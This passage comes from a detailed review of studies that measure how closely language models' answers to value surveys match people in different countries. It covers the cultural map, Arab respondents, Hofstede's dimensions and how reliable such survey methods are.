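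| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

GPT-4o's most striking improvement was for Jordan, whose distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The prompts were in English both times, so English had not prevented the model from giving answers typical of Jordanians. The prompt had to specify Jordan, just as Durmus and colleagues' prompts had to specify Russia or China.

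The remaining errors were still large. GPT-4o's average distance of 1.57 after naming a country is about as far as its default position was from Uruguay. For some countries, naming them made the match much worse:

- Finland went from 0.20 to 2.43.
- Luxembourg went from 0.59 to 2.72.
- Andorra went from 0.21 to 2.26.
- Switzerland went from 0.45 to 2.48.
- Taiwan went from 2.40 to 3.94.

Finland's match was almost bound to worsen somewhat, because the default answers were already about as close as they could get. But a distance of 2.43 is well above the average for named countries, so GPT-4o described Finns less accurately than it described most other people. Its default match with Finland probably did not come from detailed knowledge of Finns.

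*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) extends the exercise to changes over time. It places each country on the map once for every wave of the survey and compares that position with models' answers for the country at that time. As the title indicates, models are better at placing countries than at dating changes in their values. A model's answer about Jordan could therefore be right in general but fit an earlier or later period than the one in question.

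### Western, rich or like nobody?

WEIRD combines five characteristics, and a model could favour countries with some of them but not others. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, Cognitive Science Society conference, 2025) measured each characteristic separately for 64 countries and territories, using, for example, mean years of schooling for "educated" and national income per person for "rich". The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, 47 WVS questions on social values.

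They used the Wasserstein distance to compare the probabilities the model gave to the answer options with the percentages of people who chose them. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a country picks the first of four options, a model that puts all its probability on the second is one step away, and a model that puts it all on the fourth is three steps away. Dividing by the maximum of three gives distances of 0.33 and 1. The Jensen–Shannon distance that Durmus and colleagues used would be the same for both models.

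When the prompt named no country, each of the five characteristics on its own was associated with a closer match. Qi and colleagues then entered all five in one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Only "Rich" and "Western" remained statistically significant. "Rich" had the largest coefficient, −0.47, and "Western" had −0.32, where negative numbers mean a smaller distance. "Western" only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). The five measures overlap heavily and there are only 64 countries, so the order of the two could easily change with another model or set of questions. But the importance of wealth fits the high correlation with economic output that Atari and colleagues found.

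Naming the country brought GPT-3.5 Instruct slightly closer to the survey answers and reduced, but did not remove, the advantage of rich and Western countries. Qi and colleagues then grouped the countries by how well the model answered for them on each question. The model did relatively well for two groups, one that included English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and another that contained the main East Asian countries and Russia. Many studies compare a model's answers for America and China, and so can miss the countries it describes worst.

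Other researchers argue that models' answer patterns fit no group of people. Qi and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because a model can be closer to rich countries than to poor ones and still be unlike all of them. Atari and colleagues found signs of both. The choice of model also matters. Qi and colleagues avoided GPT-4 because it refused more questions and tended to give extreme probabilities. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option can't match any population that is divided on the question.

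### How well English-language models infer moral norms

A model whose default answers are Western may still describe accurately what people elsewhere think. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) tested this in models trained almost entirely on English: SBERT (a model related to BERT), three sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-3. GPT-2's training text contained very little in other languages, but about 7% of GPT-3's was not English, so GPT-3 was not strictly monolingual.

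For GPT-2 and GPT-3, they completed sentences about a country in opposite ways, such as "In [Country] getting a divorce is right" and "In [Country] getting a divorce is wrong". The moral score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two endings:

score = log(P(right) / P(wrong))

If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.02 and "wrong" 0.01, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.69. A score of zero means the two are equally likely, and a negative score means "wrong" is more likely. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores from five pairs of phrases, including "ethical" and "unethical".

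The study compared the scores with average opinions in the World Values Survey (19 moral topics, 55 countries) and a 2013 Pew survey (eight topics, 40 countries). Its benchmark was a set of moral ratings from 234 English speakers, about half of whom were from North America and Europe.

When no country was named, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the English speakers' ratings. When countries were named, the correlation with WVS answers was only 0.41 for GPT-3 and 0.21 for the largest version of GPT-2. The correlations with Pew answers were higher, at 0.50 and 0.47 respectively. When Ramezani and Xu gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions instead, its correlation was 0.35 for the WVS and 0.66 for Pew. The English speakers' ratings were easier to match, though, because they covered statements that nearly everyone accepts, such as that you should not kill people, while the surveys asked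 about divisive subjects such as abortion.

These correlations also exaggerate how well the models described individual countries. They pool every combination of topic and country, so a model that rated stealing as worse than divorce everywhere would get some credit even if it reflected no differences between countries. GPT-3 did poorly on a separate test of which topics divide countries most, rating stealing property as more controversial than abortion.

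The models were more accurate for rich Western countries than for other countries. Ramezani and Xu put the survey answers and GPT-3's scores on a common scale and found that the model overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West consider abortion, euthanasia, suicide and casual sex. It also overestimated their acceptance of political violence, the death penalty, parents beating children and a man beating his wife.

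Western defaults could explain why the model made people seem too permissive about abortion or casual sex, but they probably don't explain why it did so about wife-beating. English text may often mention such violence in connection with foreign countries, and the model may have turned that association into a norm. Ramezani and Xu raised this possibility about political violence, but could not tell whether the training text lacked information about these countries or described them mainly from an outsider's point of view.

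GPT-3 made mistakes about the West too, underestimating how acceptable people in rich Western countries find homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. So the model did not simply describe the West correctly and attribute the same views to everyone else. Ramezani and Xu tested no multilingual models for comparison, so their results don't show that training on English alone makes these errors worse.

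### Training on survey answers

Ramezani and Xu then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on sentences made from individual survey answers, in the form "A person in [Country] believes [Topic] is [Moral rating]". For testing, they held out either random combinations of country and topic, whole countries, or whole topics. The table gives the model's correlation with the held-out survey answers and with the English speakers' ratings. The correlation with the English speakers' ratings was 0.80 before fine-tuning.

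| Survey and data kept back | Before | After | English speakers' ratings, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS, random combinations | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| WVS, 11 countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| WVS, 4 topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew, random combinations | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew, 8 countries | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Pew, 2 topics | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The gains are large, but some of these tests are easier than they look. When the model was tested on a new country, it had already seen how people in dozens of other countries rated the same topics, so it could have gotten a good correlation by repeating the worldwide average. New topics are a better test of whether it had learned something general about a country. On new WVS topics, the correlation rose only to 0.51, and that figure is based on just four topics.

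However, the model became worse at predicting the English speakers' ratings, with the correlation falling by 0.08 to 0.19. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a service with users in many countries. The extra training also improved accuracy for every group of countries, although the gap between Western and non-Western groups remained.

Ramezani and Xu (2025) later proposed that such gaps might be hard to close because how a model represents right and wrong fundamentally conflicts with how it infers the norms of different cultures. If so, giving a model more facts about a country may not be enough, because its own moral associations can interfere with how it uses those facts.

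### Moral values in 48 countries

Newer models make similar mistakes. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates of moral values with the survey answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries. The participants had rated statements about six areas of morality from 1 to 5:

- Care is compassion for others.
- Equality is equal treatment and outcomes.
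- Proportionality is reward according to merit.
- Loyalty is solidarity with one's group.
- Authority is deference to leaders and tradition.
- Purity is sanctity and the avoidance of degradation.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, describes how the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate the answers of an average person from each country. They repeated every question ten times, which gave 103,680 responses, and adjusted the human data to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They measured the overall error for a country in the same way as Tao and colleagues, but with six dimensions instead of two:

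d = √(Σ(mₖ − hₖ)²)

Here mₖ is the model's estimate for area k, hₖ is the average human score for that area, and Σ means adding up the squared differences across all six areas.

The models overestimated the moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate Care and Authority in Western countries. In most countries they underestimated Equality and Purity, especially outside the West. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers also tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

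This seems to conflict with Tao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o matched Jordan closely once the prompt named the country, but the two studies asked about different things. The cultural map depends heavily on religion, authority and sexual morality, and a general impression of Jordan as religious and conservative would give roughly the right answer on those subjects. That impression helps much less in estimating how strongly Jordanians care about equality.

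Some of the underestimates could instead reflect how people use agreement scales. People in some countries tend to choose higher numbers whatever the statement, so a model that doesn't reproduce this habit will seem to underrate their moral concern. The participants also answered online, and may be better educated and more connected to the wider world than others in their country. The researchers again found large errors for non-Western populations when they used a second data set, which covers 63 countries and 29 languages and measures values such as family duty, reciprocity and bravery. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on one questionnaire.

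The researchers also tested whether prompting in English caused the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into Arabic, Spanish, Urdu and other local languages, and then prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of the non-Western populations. These prompts also named the country, so neither an English prompt nor a missing cultural cue can explain the errors.

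## How well do models answer value surveys for Arab respondents?

Models only roughly reproduce Arab respondents' answers to value surveys. When a prompt describes the respondent as Arab or Saudi, models tend to give answers that are less individualist and more accepting of hierarchy than those they give for an American, as human surveys would suggest. But they get some dimensions wrong, and they match the answers of individual Egyptians less well than those of individual Americans. Asking in Arabic helps some models slightly and others not at all.

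### Putting three regions in order

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the VSM 2013 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2. In one test, they named no nationality and used the prompt language to represent a region, with English for the United States, Chinese for China and Arabic for the Arab countries. In the other, they asked in English and told the model to answer as a person from one of the three regions. They ran only the second test on Llama 2, because Meta built it to chat in English. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

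They did not know the constants behind Hofstede's published scores, so they compared the order of the three regions on each dimension, which the constants don't affect. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of items in two rankings. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. The formula is

τ = (c − d) / √((c + d + t₁)(c + d + t₂))

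where c and d are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in only the first or only the second ranking.

On individualism, Hofstede ranks the United States first, the Arab countries second and China third. Suppose a model also ranks the United States first but swaps the other two. The two pairs that include the United States are concordant and the third pair is discordant, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the model instead gave China and the Arab countries the same score, tau would be 2/√6, or 0.82. With three regions and no ties, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so a single swap changes it a lot.

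These are the averages that Masoud and colleagues published:

| Model | Prompt language only | Persona, in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 | – | −0.73 |

Random orderings would average zero, so GPT-4 did barely better than chance and the other two did worse. Masoud and colleagues also counted how often each persona's region landed in the wrong place:

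| Model | United States | China | Arab countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Average | 81% | 67% | 82% |

The error rate for Arab countries is 82%, compared with 67% for a random ordering. Three regions can come in six orders, and any given region is in its correct place in only two of them. The average error rate for China is 67%, the same as chance.

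The percentages also rest on few cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each scored on six dimensions, and Llama 2 on five because some of its answers were missing. Across these 17 rankings, the models misplaced the United States and the Arab countries 14 times each, and GPT-4 misplaced both every time. The difference between 81% and 82% comes from averaging the three models' percentages, so these figures are not evidence that the models handled Arab countries worse than the United States.

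GPT-4's better result for China is also less informative than it looks, because a model that swaps the United States and the Arab countries makes two errors but still leaves China in the right place, whatever it has learned about China. Masoud and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have done less red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers) in Chinese, leaving the model freer to respond, but the persona prompts were all in English, which weakens this explanation.

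### Errors in the published coefficients

A bigger problem is that these results do not follow from the average answers in the paper's own appendix. The individualism formula is 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06), plus a constant. Without the constant, GPT-4's American persona scores 35(2.0 − 1.0) + 35(2.6 − 1.0), or 91, the Arab persona scores 0, and the Chinese persona scores −28. This order matches Hofstede's, so tau should be 1 and no region should be misplaced. But the published tau is 0.33, and according to the published error rate, GPT-4 misplaces the United States on every dimension.

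Power distance has a similar discrepancy. GPT-4's answers give scores of −28 for the American persona, 25 for the Arab one and 70 for the Chinese one. The paper's reference order is the United States, the Arab countries, then China. Tau must therefore be 1 if that order runs from lowest to highest score, or −1 if it runs from highest to lowest, but the paper reports −0.33.

Masoud and colleagues also varied two settings that control how random GPT-3.5's answers are, and reported that its average tau ranged from −0.39 to 0.39. But their appendix lists identical answers for the settings with the lowest and highest averages, so at least one of those averages or tables of answers must be wrong.

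The paper also makes an error in the masculinity formula. It multiplies the difference between questions 8 and 10 by 25, but the VSM manual's formula, as reprinted in *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026), uses 35. This error is harmless because the regions rank in the same order with either number.

GPT-4's answers look much better when recalculated. Hofstede's scores put the Arab countries above the United States on power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and below it on individualism and masculinity. GPT-4's persona answers have the same order on all four. This weakens the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 struggled with American and Arab culture, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate, since matching the order doesn't mean the differences are the right size.

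The appendix also shows that when GPT-3.5 answered in Arabic without a persona, its average was exactly 3, the middle of the scale, on 21 of the 24 questions, compared with 12 in English. The coefficients don't show this weakness. A model that keeps choosing the middle option is expressing hardly any values, Arab or American, so ranking its scores means little.

Masoud and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 2, one tuned for chat in English and the other in Chinese. The English version rated Americans and Chinese people as usually happy and Arabs as sometimes happy. The Chinese version rated Arabs and Chinese people as never happy and Americans as sometimes happy. Tuning in Chinese changed the answers but didn't make them more believable.

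### Matching individual Egyptians and Americans

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with those of individual participants in the World Values Survey instead of with national averages. They paired 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They then turned each participant's details, including region, into a persona. One persona was a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who had higher education and considered himself lower middle class.

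The models answered 30 survey questions as each persona, in English and in Arabic. ChatGPT wrote four versions of every question, and native speakers corrected the machine translations into Arabic. For each version, the researchers sampled five answers and kept the most common. To focus on differences between the two countries, they left out cases where the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer.

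They scored exact matches, and also gave partial credit on questions with ordered options:

score = 1 − |model's option − person's option| / (number of options − 1)

If a model picks the second of four options and the person picked the third, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The table shows the average partial-credit scores as percentages. AceGPT is Llama 2 with further training on Arabic and English, and mT0 is a multilingual model with a more even mix of languages.

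| Model | Egyptians, English | Egyptians, Arabic | Americans, English | Americans, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

The models scored an average of 59.1 for Americans and 47.2 for Egyptians, and every score for Americans was higher than every score for Egyptians. This gap is the clearest evidence in the three studies that models describe Arab respondents less accurately than American ones. But some of the gap could exist because Egyptians' answers are harder to predict from six personal details.

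Arabic prompts improved the match with Egyptians by about three points for GPT-3.5 and AceGPT. Llama 2's match worsened by about the same amount, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to how little Arabic was in its training data. mT0's partial-credit score rose, but its share of exact matches fell from 28.8% to 27.1%.

The gains also depend on which questions are included. When the researchers put back the questions on which the matched Egyptian and American agreed, GPT-3.5's gain from Arabic shrank to 0.8 points and mT0's became a loss of 0.7, while AceGPT still gained 3.2. The researchers' general conclusion that models match a culture better in its main language therefore holds firmly for only one of the four models, AceGPT, and more weakly for GPT-3.5.

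AceGPT, which adds Arabic training to Llama 2, has a smaller gap between its scores for Americans and Egyptians, mostly because it describes Americans less well. Averaged over both prompt languages, the gap was 16.8 points for Llama 2 and 5.0 for AceGPT. The extra training raised the score for Egyptians by 1.5 points, while the score for Americans fell by 10.3.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried a longer English prompt that told GPT-3.5 to reason like an anthropologist and consider the person's background and experience before answering. This raised its score for Egyptians from 48.3 to 51.0, nearly as much as switching to Arabic did in the main test. That test used Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which Egyptians don't use in everyday conversation. The researchers expect Egyptian Arabic to work better for a model with enough training in it, but they did not test this.

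### Whose answers did the models match worst?

The models matched survey answers less well for people from lower social classes, people with less education, women and younger people. These results are averages across all four models, both languages and both countries, so they don't show that the models did worst for poor Egyptians in particular.

Some groups were also very small. Of the 303 personas in each country, only 7 had a low level of education and only 6 were under 20. The class comparison is more reliable because it uses larger groups, with 25 lower-class, 90 working-class, 124 lower-middle-class and 64 upper-middle-class personas.

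The matching probably made the Egyptian group less typical of Egypt. The researchers kept an Egyptian only if an American with the same details existed, which reduced the group from 1,200 to 303, of whom 41% had higher education. If models do worse for less educated people, they may match Egyptians as a whole less closely than they matched this group.

### A September 2026 test of Saudi personas

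The models in both of those studies are now old. Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Given a question and a list of options, JEV returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, so researchers don't have to interpret prose or deal with refusals. Other researchers were already using JEV to predict how people would answer surveys, though it does not represent the best chat models of 2026.

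Asseri and Asseri had it answer the VSM 2013 as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched for age and gender, and also without a persona. They asked in English and Arabic, tried eight request set-ups, and repeated every request 30 times, which produced 288,000 answers. Answers to the same request were nearly identical across repetitions. Unless noted otherwise, the results below come from the set-up that follows TypeSafe's instructions.

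Without a persona, JEV's answers were closer to those it gave as an American than to those it gave as a Saudi. Along a line from its average American persona (0) to its average Saudi persona (1), its default answers fell at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so prompting in Arabic did not move them closer to the Saudi personas. The default answers were also far off that line. In English, they were 61.5 points from the American personas and 111.0 from the Saudi ones, so they did not closely match the American personas either.

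The table shows how many points higher or lower the Saudi personas scored than the American personas. The Arabic figures for masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence come from applying the VSM formulas to the differences on individual questions.

| Dimension | Hofstede's scores | JEV in English | JEV in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +37 | +26 |
| Individualism | −66 | −74 | −54 |
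| Masculinity | −2 | +10 | +6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +16 | +5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33 | −21 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43 | −35 |

Asseri and Asseri summarised these columns with two measures. If h is the list of Hofstede differences and d is JEV's list,

share = (d · h) / ‖h‖²

discrepancy = ‖d − h‖ / ‖h‖

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. The double bars mean the length of a list, calculated like a distance on a map. Suppose the Hofstede difference is a point 100 metres due north of the start. JEV's English result is 87 metres north and 61 metres to one side, which is 62 metres from that point, so its share is 87% and its discrepancy is 62%. Its Arabic result is 62 metres north and about 46 metres to the side, which is 60 metres from the point, so its share is 62% and its discrepancy is 60%. A result at the start would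 have a discrepancy of 100%.

Individualism and power distance account for nearly nine-tenths of the high English share, so a model that had learned only that Saudis are less individualist and more hierarchical than Americans could score well on this measure. The discrepancy also penalises errors on the other dimensions. In the other seven set-ups, the share ranged from 89% to 107% in English and from 42% to 72% in Arabic, while the discrepancy stayed between 58% and 75% in both languages.

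The largest error was in long-term orientation. Hofstede's score for Saudi Arabia is 10 points above the American one, but JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American personas in English. The direction of this difference was wrong in all eight set-ups and in both languages. On the VSM, pride in one's country and the importance of doing a service to a friend count as signs of short-term orientation, and JEV's Saudi personas gave both more weight than its American personas did.

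### Why was the difference smaller in Arabic?

An Arabic prompt has at least two parts that could affect a model's answers: the description of the person and the survey question. Asseri and Asseri separated their effects by pairing an English description with Arabic questions, and vice versa. The shares differ from those above because this test used a prompt in the style used for chat models.

| | English questions | Arabic questions |
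|---|---|---|
| English description | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic description | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Asking the questions in Arabic lowered the share by an average of 29.5 points, while writing the description in Arabic lowered it by 3.9 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

For two statements, the difference between JEV's Saudi and American personas almost disappeared in Arabic. The Saudi personas agreed more strongly in English that an organisation's rules should never be broken, by 0.54 points on the five-point scale, but the difference was only 0.06 in Arabic. For a statement about avoiding structures in which people have two bosses, the difference fell from 0.30 to zero.

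Asseri and Asseri used only the official Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the cause is Arabic itself or the wording of particular sentences. A second translation of the same statements would help separate the two. Masoud and colleagues took their Arabic questions from Hofstede's official website, so awkward wording there could have affected their results too.

More detailed personas also weakened the national difference. In English, JEV's share fell from 96% when the persona gave only a country to 85% when it added age and gender. In Arabic, it fell from 81% to 57%. If other models behave similarly, the six-part personas that AlKhamissi and colleagues used may have made the simulated Egyptian and American answers more alike.

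### One Arab score for seven countries

All three studies suggest that prompting in Arabic is a poor substitute for describing the respondent. With Arabic prompts, GPT-3.5 mostly chose the middle option, JEV's answers stayed close to those it gave for American personas, and the largest gain in the Egyptian study was about three points. Describing the respondent worked better for GPT-4 and JEV, at least for getting the direction of the differences right. But each study compared models against a different Arab target, and the one that Masoud and colleagues used, a single set of scores for "Arab countries", has a weak basis.

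Those scores go back to 141 employees of the computer company IBM, whom Hofstede surveyed in seven countries in 1969 and 1972. IBM later destroyed the country-level data, and only results for the whole region survived. Almutairi, Heller and Yen (2021), in *Reclaiming the heterogeneity of the Arab states*, surveyed 775 students in the same seven countries with the VSM 2013 and calculated separate scores:

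| Dimension | Old Arab score | Kuwait | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Lebanon | Iraq | Egypt | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 80 | 73 | 72 | 74 | 62 | 97 | 80 | 103 |
| Individualism | 38 | 39 | 48 | 36 | 43 | 31 | 37 | 35 |
| Masculinity | 52 | 45 | 43 | 52 | 48 | 53 | 55 | 66 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 68 | 70 | 64 | 66 | 57 | 96 | 55 | 67 |
| Long-term orientation | – | 19 | 27 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 42 | 15 |
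| Indulgence | – | 29 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 23 | −2 | 74 |

The countries are fairly similar on individualism, and all of them are far below the American score of 91. They differ more on power distance, where Libya is 41 points above Lebanon. That gap is slightly larger than the 40 points between the old Arab score and the American one. A model that gave 80 for every Arab country would match the old Arab score, but it would be 18 points too high for Lebanon and 23 too low for Libya.

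These newer scores come from samples of 90 to 130 students per country, none with work experience, so they may not hold for older or less educated people. Almutairi and colleagues think Libya's unusually high indulgence score may reflect students' optimism after the fall of the country's dictatorship. They chose the constants so that the seven countries' average would match the old Arab score, which makes the differences between countries more informative than the levels. Long-term orientation and indulgence had no old Arab score to match, so comparing those two rows with American scores is especially risky.

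The benchmark scores for a single country can vary. The publisher of the country scores revised several Arab ones in May 2022 after a journal article, according to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*. The published Saudi profile that Asseri and Asseri used has a power distance of 95 and an individualism of 25, compared with 72 and 48 among the Saudi students. When Asseri and Asseri measured JEV against the student scores instead, its share in English rose from 87% to 104% and its discrepancy from 62% to 69%. The same answers can therefore seem to understate the Saudi–American difference or slightly overstate it, depending on which Saudi scores are used as the reference.

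## How far can survey results from language models be trusted?

Survey results can support broad comparisons, such as that a model's answers are closer to Americans' than to Egyptians', but not precise ones, such as that a model is closer to Finland than to Sweden. Small changes in wording or layout can shift a model's answers by as much as the differences between countries. The questionnaires also have weaknesses that would matter even if models answered consistently.

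### Forced choices and free answers

Researchers usually make a model pick one of a survey's options, which few chatbot users do. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied how much this matters in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents agree or disagree with each proposition, strongly or not, and have no neutral option. The test measures political views rather than national culture, but many value surveys have a similar format.

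The researchers first gave ten models the propositions and options without requiring a choice. Five of the models, four of them from OpenAI, gave at most one valid answer. The most compliant model chose an option only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Requiring a choice therefore produces answers that many models would not otherwise give.

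The researchers then rephrased the opening question in ten ways for GPT-3.5 and the small open-weight model Mistral 7B, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14. When asked for its "thoughts", GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view".

Finally, they had the two models take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition changed in the other direction. This suggests that the format affects how readily a model agrees with anything, and researchers could mistake that readiness for a cultural trait.

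Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found more reassuring results in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models gave fairly similar answers across paraphrases, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The models were at least as consistent as 165 human participants, who answered only controversial questions about American topics.

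Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on one small model and one older one. The choice of topics also matters. Moore and colleagues found that models were less consistent on controversial subjects such as euthanasia, and value surveys include many of these. Consistency across languages also has a drawback, because a model that gives the same answer in every language is not adapting to local norms.

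A model's general leaning can be stable even if its exact score isn't. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten multiple-choice wordings, and both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the political compass under all ten. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites similar evidence from Rozado that models lean the same way politically across different questionnaires.

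### Stability, extrapolation and steering

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether survey results are stable, whether a model's alignment on a few issues predicts its alignment on others, and whether prompts can reliably steer a model toward a culture. They used five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so small model size can't explain the problems they found.

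Researchers tested the stability of models' answers on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with human answers from 15 countries, including Jordan and Lebanon. They reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A change in question format could therefore shift a model's answers as much as a typical difference in opinion between countries.

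They also tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters as pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Asking the models for two or three sentences of reasoning significantly changed their ratings on three dimensions. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales significantly changed the ratings on five dimensions.

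Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues examined this claim by asking GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would prefer to save. Its answers favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when it could. The neutral answers aren't necessarily more informative than the forced choices, because a model may have learned to avoid stating such preferences and still favour some countries when a task requires a choice.

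To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the VSM 2013 as typical people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the groups matched the original ones little better than chance. The same was true of the human scores, which is a reason not to generalise from one dimension to a whole culture, whether the answers come from people or models. Only one of the five models answered for each country, so some apparent differences between countries could be differences between models.

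To test steering, researchers asked the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between people from different countries. Using a prompt that software had optimised with example questions and human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. By this measure, people from another country were still a better guide to a country's opinions than a model answering on its behalf.

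Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. GlobalOpinionQA contains percentages, so the human figures are presumably national averages, and a model that picks one option can't exactly match an average that falls between two. The ratios also don't show whether naming a country improved the answers, because they include no comparison with unsteered answers. Tao and colleagues made that comparison on the cultural map and found that naming the country improved the match for most countries. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make cultural surveys of models fundamentally invalid.

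### How much of a model's position is noise?

The cultural map that Tao and colleagues used has since had a more direct test. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked its ten questions of twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They used 30 English prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent, and repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they calculated

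noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first two terms are the standard deviations of the model's answers across repetitions and across prompts, and the last is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question combinations (42%). Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map. For comparison, GPT-4o's average distance from the correct position was 1.57 after Tao and colleagues named a country.

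This ratio measures how well the survey distinguishes between models, not whether they share a tilt. If all twelve models gave similar Western answers, the denominator would be small and the ratio high, even though the tilt was clear. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map. The other two could not be placed because they refused some questions. AceGPT, the Arabic-centred model, refused the one about national pride.

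Survey results also depend on how the model's answers are chosen. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four open-weight models with World Values Survey respondents by putting answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging the squared differences. When Mistral 7B explained its reasoning and Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, its distance from Americans was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When the model instead produced the most probable word at each step, the distance was 0.188, more than twice the largest distance between any two of the countries (0.069, between Germany and Iran).

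### Why distances from published VSM scores mean little

Studies that use the VSM have a further problem, which perfectly stable answers would not solve. As *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out, nobody has reported the constants that went into the published country scores. If M and H are the model's and the country's scores before adding the constants C₁ and C₂, the measured gap is

(M + C₁) − (H + C₂) = (M − H) + (C₁ − C₂)

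A researcher knows M, C₁ and the published total H + C₂, but not H or C₂ separately, so they can't determine the real gap, M − H, from these numbers.

Suppose a model scores 5 on power distance when answering as an Arab and −25 when answering as an American, before any constant is added. Hofstede's published scores are 80 for the Arab countries and 40 for the United States.

| Constant added | Arab persona | Gap from 80 | American persona | Gap from 40 | Difference between personas |
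|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 75 | −25 | 65 | 30 |
| 50 | 55 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
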